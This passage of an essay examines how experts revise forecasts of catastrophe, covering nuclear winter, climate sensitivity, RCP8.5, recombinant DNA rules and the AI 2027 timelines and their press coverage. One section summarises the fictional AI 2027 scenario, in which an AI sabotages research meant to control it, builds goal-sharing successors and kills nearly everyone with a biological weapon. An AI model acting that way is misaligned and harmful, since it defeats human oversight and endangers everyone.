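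That winter Sagan (1983) wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. In the same article he raised the possibility of human extinction and called for the world to cut its nuclear arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. Critics soon suspected that he had chosen the science to suit the policy. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", a remark that the hostile blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes with approval. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, argued that politics seemed to have influenced some of the modellers' assumptions and some of the criticisms.

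The estimate soon fell. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) reported results from a three-dimensional model in which the oceans gave off heat, winds spread the smoke unevenly and rain removed much of it. In the model, land at northern middle latitudes cooled by about 12 °C after a war in July, and mostly recovered within weeks. They preferred the name "nuclear fall" and considered a global apocalypse extremely improbable, though they still expected damage to countries far from the fighting.

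Neither model could determine how much smoke there would be. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, showed that published smoke estimates allowed anything from minor to massive effects on the climate. The range is so wide because modellers calculate the soot in the stratosphere by multiplying five uncertain numbers: the area burned, the fuel per square kilometre, the share of that fuel that burns, the soot from each tonne burned, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each number could be half or double the best guess, the product could be 32 times too high or too low. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, a typical error is a factor of 2^√5, or nearly five.

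In 1990 Turco and his original co-authors revised their estimate, now expecting middle-latitude land to cool by roughly 20 °C after a war in July and by only a few degrees after one in winter. This was milder than their 1983 figure because they had accepted the three-dimensional models. It was harsher than Thompson and Schneider's estimate, partly because they accounted for sunlight lifting the smoke to heights where rain could not wash it out.

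The Kuwait oil fires tested that lifting the following year. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests in South Asia. The smoke turned day into night near the Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lowest few kilometres and was gone within days or weeks. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes. Defenders of nuclear winter replied that hundreds of separate wells do not heat the air as a burning city does. They are probably right, but Sagan had not made that exception beforehand. Everyone should have lowered their estimate of how high smoke rises and kept the rest of the calculation the same.

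Estimates rose again in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model that included the ocean and the whole stratosphere. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, the smoke lingered for years instead of months, and the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average, with parts of North America and Eurasia cooling by more than 20 °C. The global average isn't directly comparable to the −25 °C of 1983, which was a temperature reached on land rather than a drop averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* contrasts the two figures as though the effect had shrunk to a fraction of its size.

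Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites two more pieces of evidence for nuclear winter. In 2019 researchers reran the 1983 case with current arsenals and two modern climate models, and again got a nuclear winter. In 2017 satellites recorded smoke from Canadian forest fires rising far into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, so the lifting that failed in Kuwait does happen in some fires. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires that a war between India and Pakistan would start, and found that too little soot would rise to change the climate much. Robock's group objected that the team had modelled a place with too little to burn.

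The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the independent review that Congress ordered in 2021. Its committee examined cases ranging from a single explosion to a large exchange, and found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to their effects on the climate. It recommended that different groups run their models on the same cases. At the launch, the committee also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that scientists still disagree about the size of the effect.

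Over four decades the estimates fell, rose and diverged, so they did not drift in one direction. Most of the changes can be traced to the ocean, the smoke's lifetime or the fuel in a city. The field should worry that *Nature* published a warning about the smoke figures in 1986 and the National Academies' committee was still asking for better ones in 2025.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the world eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney took the results of two groups of modellers, added a half-degree margin at each end, and arrived at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research every six or seven years, has revised the range since.

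| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | About 3 °C |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None given |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | About 3 °C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

The best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has moved up and down without a clear trend. New evidence should narrow the range on average, but it can also widen it. This happened in 2013, when calculations from recent warming gave lower values than the models did, and the IPCC's experts could not agree on a best estimate. In 2021 they narrowed the range by combining the physics of clouds and other processes with the warming since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. They also gave less weight to several new models that overestimated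 past warming.

The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was repeated, but its meaning changed. Charney's committee attached no probability to its range, while the IPCC called its 2013 range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had become an anchor, which experts kept while its meaning shifted. An estimate may stay the same because experts have learned nothing new, or because none of them wanted to be the first to change it.

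Since 2001 the IPCC has defined its words for likelihood by number. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. It uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, for the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree on it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that many took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the number beside the word helped.

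### An error and a revision

An estimate that uses defined likelihood terms can still rest on a bad source. In 2007 the IPCC rated the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine's account of one scientist's remarks in 1999. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. Reviewers had asked for better evidence before publication, and in late 2009 the IPCC's chairman called an Indian government paper disputing the claim "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the date in January 2010.

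In 2011, after an outside review of its methods, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report a possible mistake, the scientists responsible for that part of the report must examine it, and the IPCC publishes a correction if they confirm it. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. The IPCC leaves new findings for its next assessment. This separation helps readers tell whether an estimate changed because of an avoidable mistake or because of new evidence.

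President Trump ignored the distinction in May 2026, when he wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. He meant RCP8.5, an emissions scenario from 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the scenario's designers chose it from about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. Many climate scientists, who use such scenarios but do not build them, nevertheless presented it as "business as usual". In 2017 two researchers questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this scenario.

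The scientists who design scenarios for the next round of climate models finally dropped the high-emissions scenario in April. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such high emissions "have become implausible", given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Trump's post confused these scientists with the IPCC, which relies on their scenarios but is a separate body, and mistook the scenario for a forecast.

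A more serious complaint is that the words "have become" suggest the world was once heading for RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues concede that this was never likely. RCP8.5 has about 1.7 °C more warming by 2100 than is expected under today's policies. They attribute about 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress, based on the average of older scenarios without climate policy. The remaining 1 °C is the difference between a worst case and a sensible central estimate. They add that nobody can know what would have happened without that progress.

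*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares four generations of scenarios using one simple climate model. The highest scenarios in the three earlier generations produced 4.6, 4.9 and 4.6 °C of warming by 2100. The highest new scenario, in which governments roll back their climate policies, produces 3.3 °C, and keeping 2025 policies unchanged produces 2.9 °C. The top of the range hardly moved for two decades, then fell by more than a degree, years after critics had argued for lowering it. Experts seem to have given the evidence too little weight, although updating scenarios only every six or seven years would produce jumps even if every expert revised promptly.

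The dispute is now about the new scenarios. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, finds no plausible scenario with a central estimate above 3 °C, and his median is 2.1 °C. He keeps only scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy projections, while Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted their top scenario to be as high as plausible. Severe warming is still possible with lower emissions because climate sensitivity is uncertain. Hausfather's range for the new top scenario reaches 4.4 °C, and if policies are frozen, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

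Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because, they say, researchers disagree on the judgments this would require. They also warn readers not to treat the middle scenario as the most likely. Many will anyway, just as they treated RCP8.5 as business as usual. Even rough, disputed probabilities would be safer than leaving readers to supply their own.

### Do scientists err towards caution?

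Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they ask for more evidence for dramatic claims than for mild ones. If that is right, estimates of harm should drift upwards as evidence accumulates, and anyone could predict the direction of the next revision.

Brysse and colleagues' strongest example is sea level rise. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of up to 59 cm by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because nobody could model it well. Many readers took 59 cm as a ceiling. The comparable figure had been 110 cm in 1990 and 88 cm in 2001, and it rose again to 98 cm in 2013 and 101 cm in 2021. The comparison is rough because the figures rest on different methods and emissions. Brysse and colleagues identified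 a real fault in how the IPCC handled the ice, and experts should correct such omissions. But the widespread use of RCP8.5 as a central case erred in the other direction, so nobody should adjust every scientific estimate by a standard amount on the assumption that scientists are too cautious.

### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists in the 1970s had to revise safety rules as well as an estimate. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes, or that would join DNA from animal viruses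 to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed rules in June 1976 and banned some experiments.

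The NIH wrote the rules before anyone had measured the danger, and researchers then set out to measure it. Volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which soon disappeared from their guts. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make that strain capable of causing an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

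The biologists sensibly began with strict rules when they knew least, ran experiments that could have shown they were wrong, and relaxed the rules in stages, so that each stage exposed more people and provided more evidence. A small trial alone would not have provided enough evidence. If n exposures cause no illness, the true risk per exposure could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that risk there is still a 5% chance of seeing no illness. A thousand harmless exposures therefore can't rule out a risk of 3 in 1,000. Fifty years of ordinary laboratory work, with no known epidemic from it, have greatly lowered that limit.

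Critics dispute how much the evidence drove the relaxation. The historian Susan Wright argued that scientists who wanted to get on with their research, and who feared restrictive laws and foreign competitors, defined the danger too narrowly. The Falmouth meeting concentrated on whether one weakened strain could cause epidemics, and left open the risks to laboratory workers and from other organisms. Some opponents noted that certain forms of the cloned viral DNA caused infections when researchers injected them into animals. The organisers at Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and most of the people who judged the risk wanted to run the experiments. By contrast, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the moratorium had been a mistake because there was never good evidence of danger.

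Watson's complaint is the weaker one, since nobody had that evidence either way in 1974 and most experiments were delayed only briefly. Wright's is harder to answer, because although the conclusion about the laboratory strain has held up, that doesn't show the people who reached it were independent enough. A regulator who copies Asilomar should put some people on the panel who gain nothing from relaxing the rules.

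### What an AI assessment could copy

None of these fields has always revised its estimates well, but an AI assessment could copy several of their habits. Nuclear winter researchers give a figure for each step from burning city to failed harvest, so when two teams disagree, readers can see which step they disagree about. Climate modellers have many teams run the same cases, as the National Academies' committee wants nuclear winter researchers to do. The IPCC gives numerical definitions for its terms for likelihood and distinguishes errors from new findings. The NIH changed its precautions when experiments tested the fears behind them.

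The *International AI Safety Report* already has some of this. The 2026 edition opens with a list of developments since the previous year, and each section covers what has changed and where evidence is missing. Outside specialists review early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations then comments on a full draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. For the first time, Bengio and colleagues also included forecasts of AI capabilities and scenarios of progress to 2030.

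The summary is less precise about likelihood. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, but they give no probabilities there, so readers have to guess, as they did with RCP8.5. They put no probability on loss of control either. If every edition gave a probability for the same event, readers could see how far the experts had moved. After enough editions and enough events, they could also see whether the experts were drifting.

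The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field "requires a commitment to revision". The panel has a mandate to record disagreements as well as consensus, and it plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027. The two bodies could check each other's work, as the asteroid centres do, though Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

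Annual reports can also go out of date between editions when the subject changes this quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of task leading systems can manage doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, task length would grow 3.3 to 8 times in a year, so the half-hour figure would be badly out of date before the next edition.

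If a measured ability rises predictably, a forecast should already include the rise. Bengio and colleagues could have printed the current figure alongside the one expected for the following year, which would have been between 100 minutes and four hours if those doubling times held. If the next edition reported a full working day, readers would know how much of the increase had surprised the experts and how much to revise forecasts for 2030.

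## How to announce a changed forecast

An expert who changes an estimate for good reasons still has to tell the public, and most people will learn of the change from a headline. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, experienced this in January 2026, when newspapers reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed his forecast for the destruction of humanity by several years. He had actually moved his own date for human-level AI about two and a half years later, and by April he had reversed more than half of that change.

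### What *AI 2027* described

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents get better at programming until, in early 2027, they can do nearly all of it. China then steals the company's best model. AI now does much of the research that produces better AI, so each improvement speeds up the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

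Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and the AI builds successors that share its goals, comes to run almost everything, and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and keeps control.

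Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck but could not find one they believed. He also recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Anyone writing such a story has to choose one set of goals, even if every set is unlikely.

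### Why the title had 2027 in it

Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when he and Lifland began the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024. By the time they published, his median had slipped to 2028. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been "annoying". Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

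The technical supplement, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (2025), gave dates for an earlier milestone: AI that can do any programming task the best company engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

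*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* makes the case for later dates. It argues that real software engineering requires a good deal of prioritizing and talking to teammates, which a coding test leaves out. Two of the three intervals span more than 20 years, which the title did not indicate.

### Eight years of medians

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists the two main forecasters' median dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group uses AGI to mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

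| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figure is a reconstruction from Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the project guessed "maybe" implied a median of 2070. Even so, both forecasters' medians clearly moved earlier, Kokotajlo's by four decades between 2018 and the end of 2022, and Lifland's by almost three decades between 2021 and April 2025. One early reason Lifland gave, in 2022, was that AI had done much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

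In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later by two and a half years, and Lifland moved his by three and a half. Kokotajlo had begun in February, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him that AI would need extra time to get from high test scores to useful work inside a company.

### A curve that reached infinity

Another reason was a fault in the project's own model. It started from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend until it reached the level they thought full automation of coding required. In one version of the model each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With 4.5 months for the first doubling, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

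4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

This curve therefore reaches infinity around the start of 2029, no matter what AI can do today or what level of ability the forecasters require. An outside critic who had read the code pointed this out in June 2025. The critic added that the forecasters had little evidence for the 10% but treated it as certain, although it largely determined the answer. Someone who reran the model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still got 2026 as the most likely year for superhuman coders.

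The forecasters agreed to fix several mistakes and paid the critic $500. They still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they doubted that the corrections would move their overall median much, but they later added that the corrections might. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers.

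Lifland still defends the general shape of the curve. He told AXRP that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens on an ordinary exponential. He conceded that the exact shape is very hard to determine. His argument is a fair reason to expect a curve of this kind eventually, but it doesn't show that the curve will bend this decade, and the forecast date depended on that.

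### How a revision became a retreat

The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model at the end of December. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It compared 2027, the old date for AI that codes on its own, with the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and, like The Independent, quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published. Both stories therefore contained the evidence that their main comparison was wrong.

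The AI Futures Project objected that several papers had implied it was confident about 2027 and had compared its old mode with a new figure that was close to a median. It also objected that they had treated the dates on its website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was showing results from Lifland's more cautious settings.

The second mistake can make an unchanged forecast look as if it has been pushed back. The engineer with the ageing sluice gate gave 2028 as her mode and 2032 as her median. A reporter who compares the two can announce a four-year postponement.

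Measured the same way both times, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI did move, from 2028 to December 2030. The papers were right that it had moved later, but a reader who saw 2027 turn into 2034 would have thought the change was nearly three times as large as it was.

The project accepted part of the blame. It said that comparing the mode with the median was tricky because it had not displayed its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and that other readers had been confused too. It switched the website to Kokotajlo's settings. It had added a note to the scenario in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was the most likely year and the medians were somewhat later, but by then *AI 2027* had been online for more than seven months. A group that puts its mode in a title should expect people to quote that year as its forecast.

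The mistake kept appearing after the correction. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, although by then he had brought his dates forward twice.

### Grading the scenario

Forecasters who write a detailed scenario can start checking it long before its final date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measured quantity with the scenario's. A pace of 65% means that ten months after publication, a quantity had reached the level the scenario predicted for six and a half months. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65% and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

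The group's dates imply that the story reaches full automation of coding about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, that would take 20 / 0.75 = 27 months, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months, until early 2028.

The grade depends heavily on how the graders average the predictions. In February, grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Using 84% instead of 58% shifts the forecast date for automated coding by ten months. The forecasters also chose the measures and graded themselves, but they did so openly, so others can redo the calculations.

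The August grades were mixed. The story put Chinese developers about six months behind the leading American company, and the real gap was about seven. It also described that company as well protected against cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, which Lifland and Kokotajlo did not think was true of Anthropic or OpenAI. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased according to the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, and perhaps they should have. But they were right to count the miss, because forecasters who change the measure after seeing the result can make a wrong forecast look right.

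### The dates come forward in 2026

The group's 2026 revisions concern three milestones that are easy to confuse. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. AGI, which covers nearly all cognitive work, should come last.

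| Milestone and forecaster | Old median | New median | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Automated coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| AGI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | April 2026 |
| AGI, Lifland | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | 2027 | November 2026 |

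The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave specific reasons for the April changes. New models had continued the fast recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the task length he required of an automated coder from three years of one person's work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

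A rough calculation can show how much each change shortened the forecast. Suppose ten doublings separated AI from the old bar. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would shorten the wait by 15 months, from 55 to 40. Lowering the bar by a factor of three would remove log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about another six months. Most of the revision would then rest on measurements, and a smaller part on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. If a forecaster announces the two effects separately, readers can accept the measurements even if they doubt the impression.

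FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the sequence from the perspective of the more cautious forecasters. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic gradually moved their forecasts towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026.

In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked 2 times as fast with AI, that the extra speed (this multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. A third method based on company revenue gave a similar date, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three agreed. But the same people had guessed the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged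 that its forecasters might have unconsciously favored their existing views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Assuming, as before, that nobody deliberately slows development, they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the forecaster. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

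When a measurement seems that unlikely, either the model or the measurement may be at fault. Imagine someone who trusts the 4% completely, and who thinks METR would get such a result 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. That person should now give a real speed-up of that size a probability of

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

Lifland and colleagues evidently trusted their model much less than this. They said it had been wrong and that they had no strong conclusion about why. That is reasonable, given how often they had already repaired the model, but it means their new dates depend more on METR's estimate and less on a worked-out theory.

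In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have revised their forecasts too far. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but now thinks that extra computing power for experiments may explain as much of the acceleration as AI does, and that Anthropic's staff overstate how much faster AI makes them. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 40% of headcount, which he converts to a speed-up of only 1.3 times. He also points out that METR measured the automation of AI research but did not measure how quickly automated research would lead to AGI. This last objection is the strongest, but it applies much more to the group's AGI forecast than to its forecast of automated researchers.

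Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast dates should be earlier, but suspects that many people are only now making revisions they should have made months ago. Informed people still disagreed widely in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo put the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%.

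The November post also repeated the mistake of the original title. Its heading, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the probability and the condition, and "after all" invites people to conclude that the forecasters had originally expected 2027. Kokotajlo did better in conversation with Patel, where he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". If that doesn't happen in 2027, newspapers will be able to report another retreat and quote the heading.

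### How audiences take a changed forecast

Forecasters often fear that people will trust them less if they change their minds in public. The psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested this in 2020 by asking people to decide whether to close schools based on successive snow forecasts. Some pairs of forecasts were inconsistent and some were inaccurate, and inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did. In a second study, published in 2023, inconsistency raised trust a little, perhaps because it alerted people to the uncertainty. Half of the participants in that study also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow, the level at which they were supposed to close the schools. They made better decisions than the other participants and lost less trust in the forecaster when a forecast was wrong.

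These results favour revising promptly, but they concern snow forecasts, which people can check against the snowfall the next morning. People following AI forecasts see years of revisions before the outcome, so they have little except inconsistency to judge the forecasts by.

Stating the uncertainty from the start seems to reduce trust only slightly. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure, for example on unemployment or migration, and others read the same figure with its uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of a numerical range. The figures described the present, so the finding may not fully apply to a forecast with an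 interval from 2026 to after 2050.

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested something closer to a revised catastrophe forecast, in five survey experiments on COVID-19 science with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise short-term support for policies based on them, but if the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink or trust could fall. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some settings. For a group that expects to revise its forecast every few months, playing down uncertainty is the worse choice, because a reversal is nearly certain.

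More recent work suggests that a reputation for admitting error helps. In five studies with 2,034 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Jonah Koetke and colleagues found that people trusted scientists more, and believed their research more, when the scientists were described as intellectually humble. The effect may be smaller in practice, because it is easier to like a scientist who is described as admitting mistakes than one who repeatedly changes a forecast date.

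Readers may also expect the next revision to go in the same direction as the last. Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen called this the trend effect in *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015). In their experiments, people who learned that an expert had changed an estimate tended to expect another change the same way. If the estimated chance of a landslide has risen from 60% to 70%, they expect the next figure to be higher still. This is a mistake when the forecast is the probability of a fixed event, because the current estimate should already equal the expected value of the next one (the martingale property).

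Readers have a better excuse when the forecast is a date, because each year without the event moves the median later even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. Suppose the sluice gate holds through 2028 and the engineer learns nothing else. She must discard the 26% probability she had given to failure by then, and her median moves from 2032 to about 2038, if the chances for 2033–2045 are spread evenly. This effect on the AI forecasts of 2025 was small, because the forecasters had given little probability to that year. But anyone who saw Kokotajlo's median go from 2027 to 2028 to 2030 and expected 2032 next would have been surprised in April.

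### A model revision notice

The notice below is an illustrative version of the announcement of January 2026. The dates and reasons come from the project's own accounts.

> In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028. It is now December 2030. Eli Lifland's has moved from 2031 to January 2035. AGI here means AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work, and the median is the date by which we think it has a 50% chance of existing. The 2027 in the title of our scenario was the single most likely year, so it isn't comparable with these dates. We changed our forecasts because AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and because in our new model, AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. We still think AGI could be built within a few years, and we still cannot say with confidence in which year. This revision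 is about when AGI will arrive, not how dangerous it would be. We plan to update these dates in April and do not know whether they will move earlier or later.

A newspaper is likely to copy the first two sentences, so each gives the old and new figures for the same person, milestone and measure. The last sentence is for readers inclined to see a trend. The project wrote something similar in April, when it opened the next update by reminding readers that it had promised to revise in both directions.

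The forecasters could improve the notice by adding the old and new chances of AGI before a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. A shift in the median can make a change in the forecast look larger than it is. If the engineer moved ten percentage points from the years up to 2030 to "later or never", her median would jump by more than four years, from 2032 to the start of 2037. A council that saw only the median might cancel the repairs, although the chance that the gate fails by the end of 2030 would still be 32%.

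The notice should also reach the people who saw the original forecast, as the closure notices for the asteroid 2024 YR4 did. The AI Futures Project cannot write to everyone who read its scenario, but it can put the notice at the top of the scenario's page and send it to every newspaper that reported the old date.

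## How to judge a warning when the disaster did not come

Even when a forecaster states her warning clearly and announces every revision, the predicted date may pass without a disaster. People then have to decide whether the precautions worked or the danger was never there. If a town raises its dike after a flood warning and stays dry that spring, its residents learn almost nothing about whether the warning was right, because the dike would have kept the town dry whether or not the river rose. They would learn much more from a neighbouring town that had not raised its dike.

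### What a quiet outcome is worth

Suppose someone gives a danger a probability of 50%, and people take precautions. If the danger is real, the precautions will keep it invisible 90% of the time. If it isn't real, nothing will happen in any case. After a quiet outcome the probability should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

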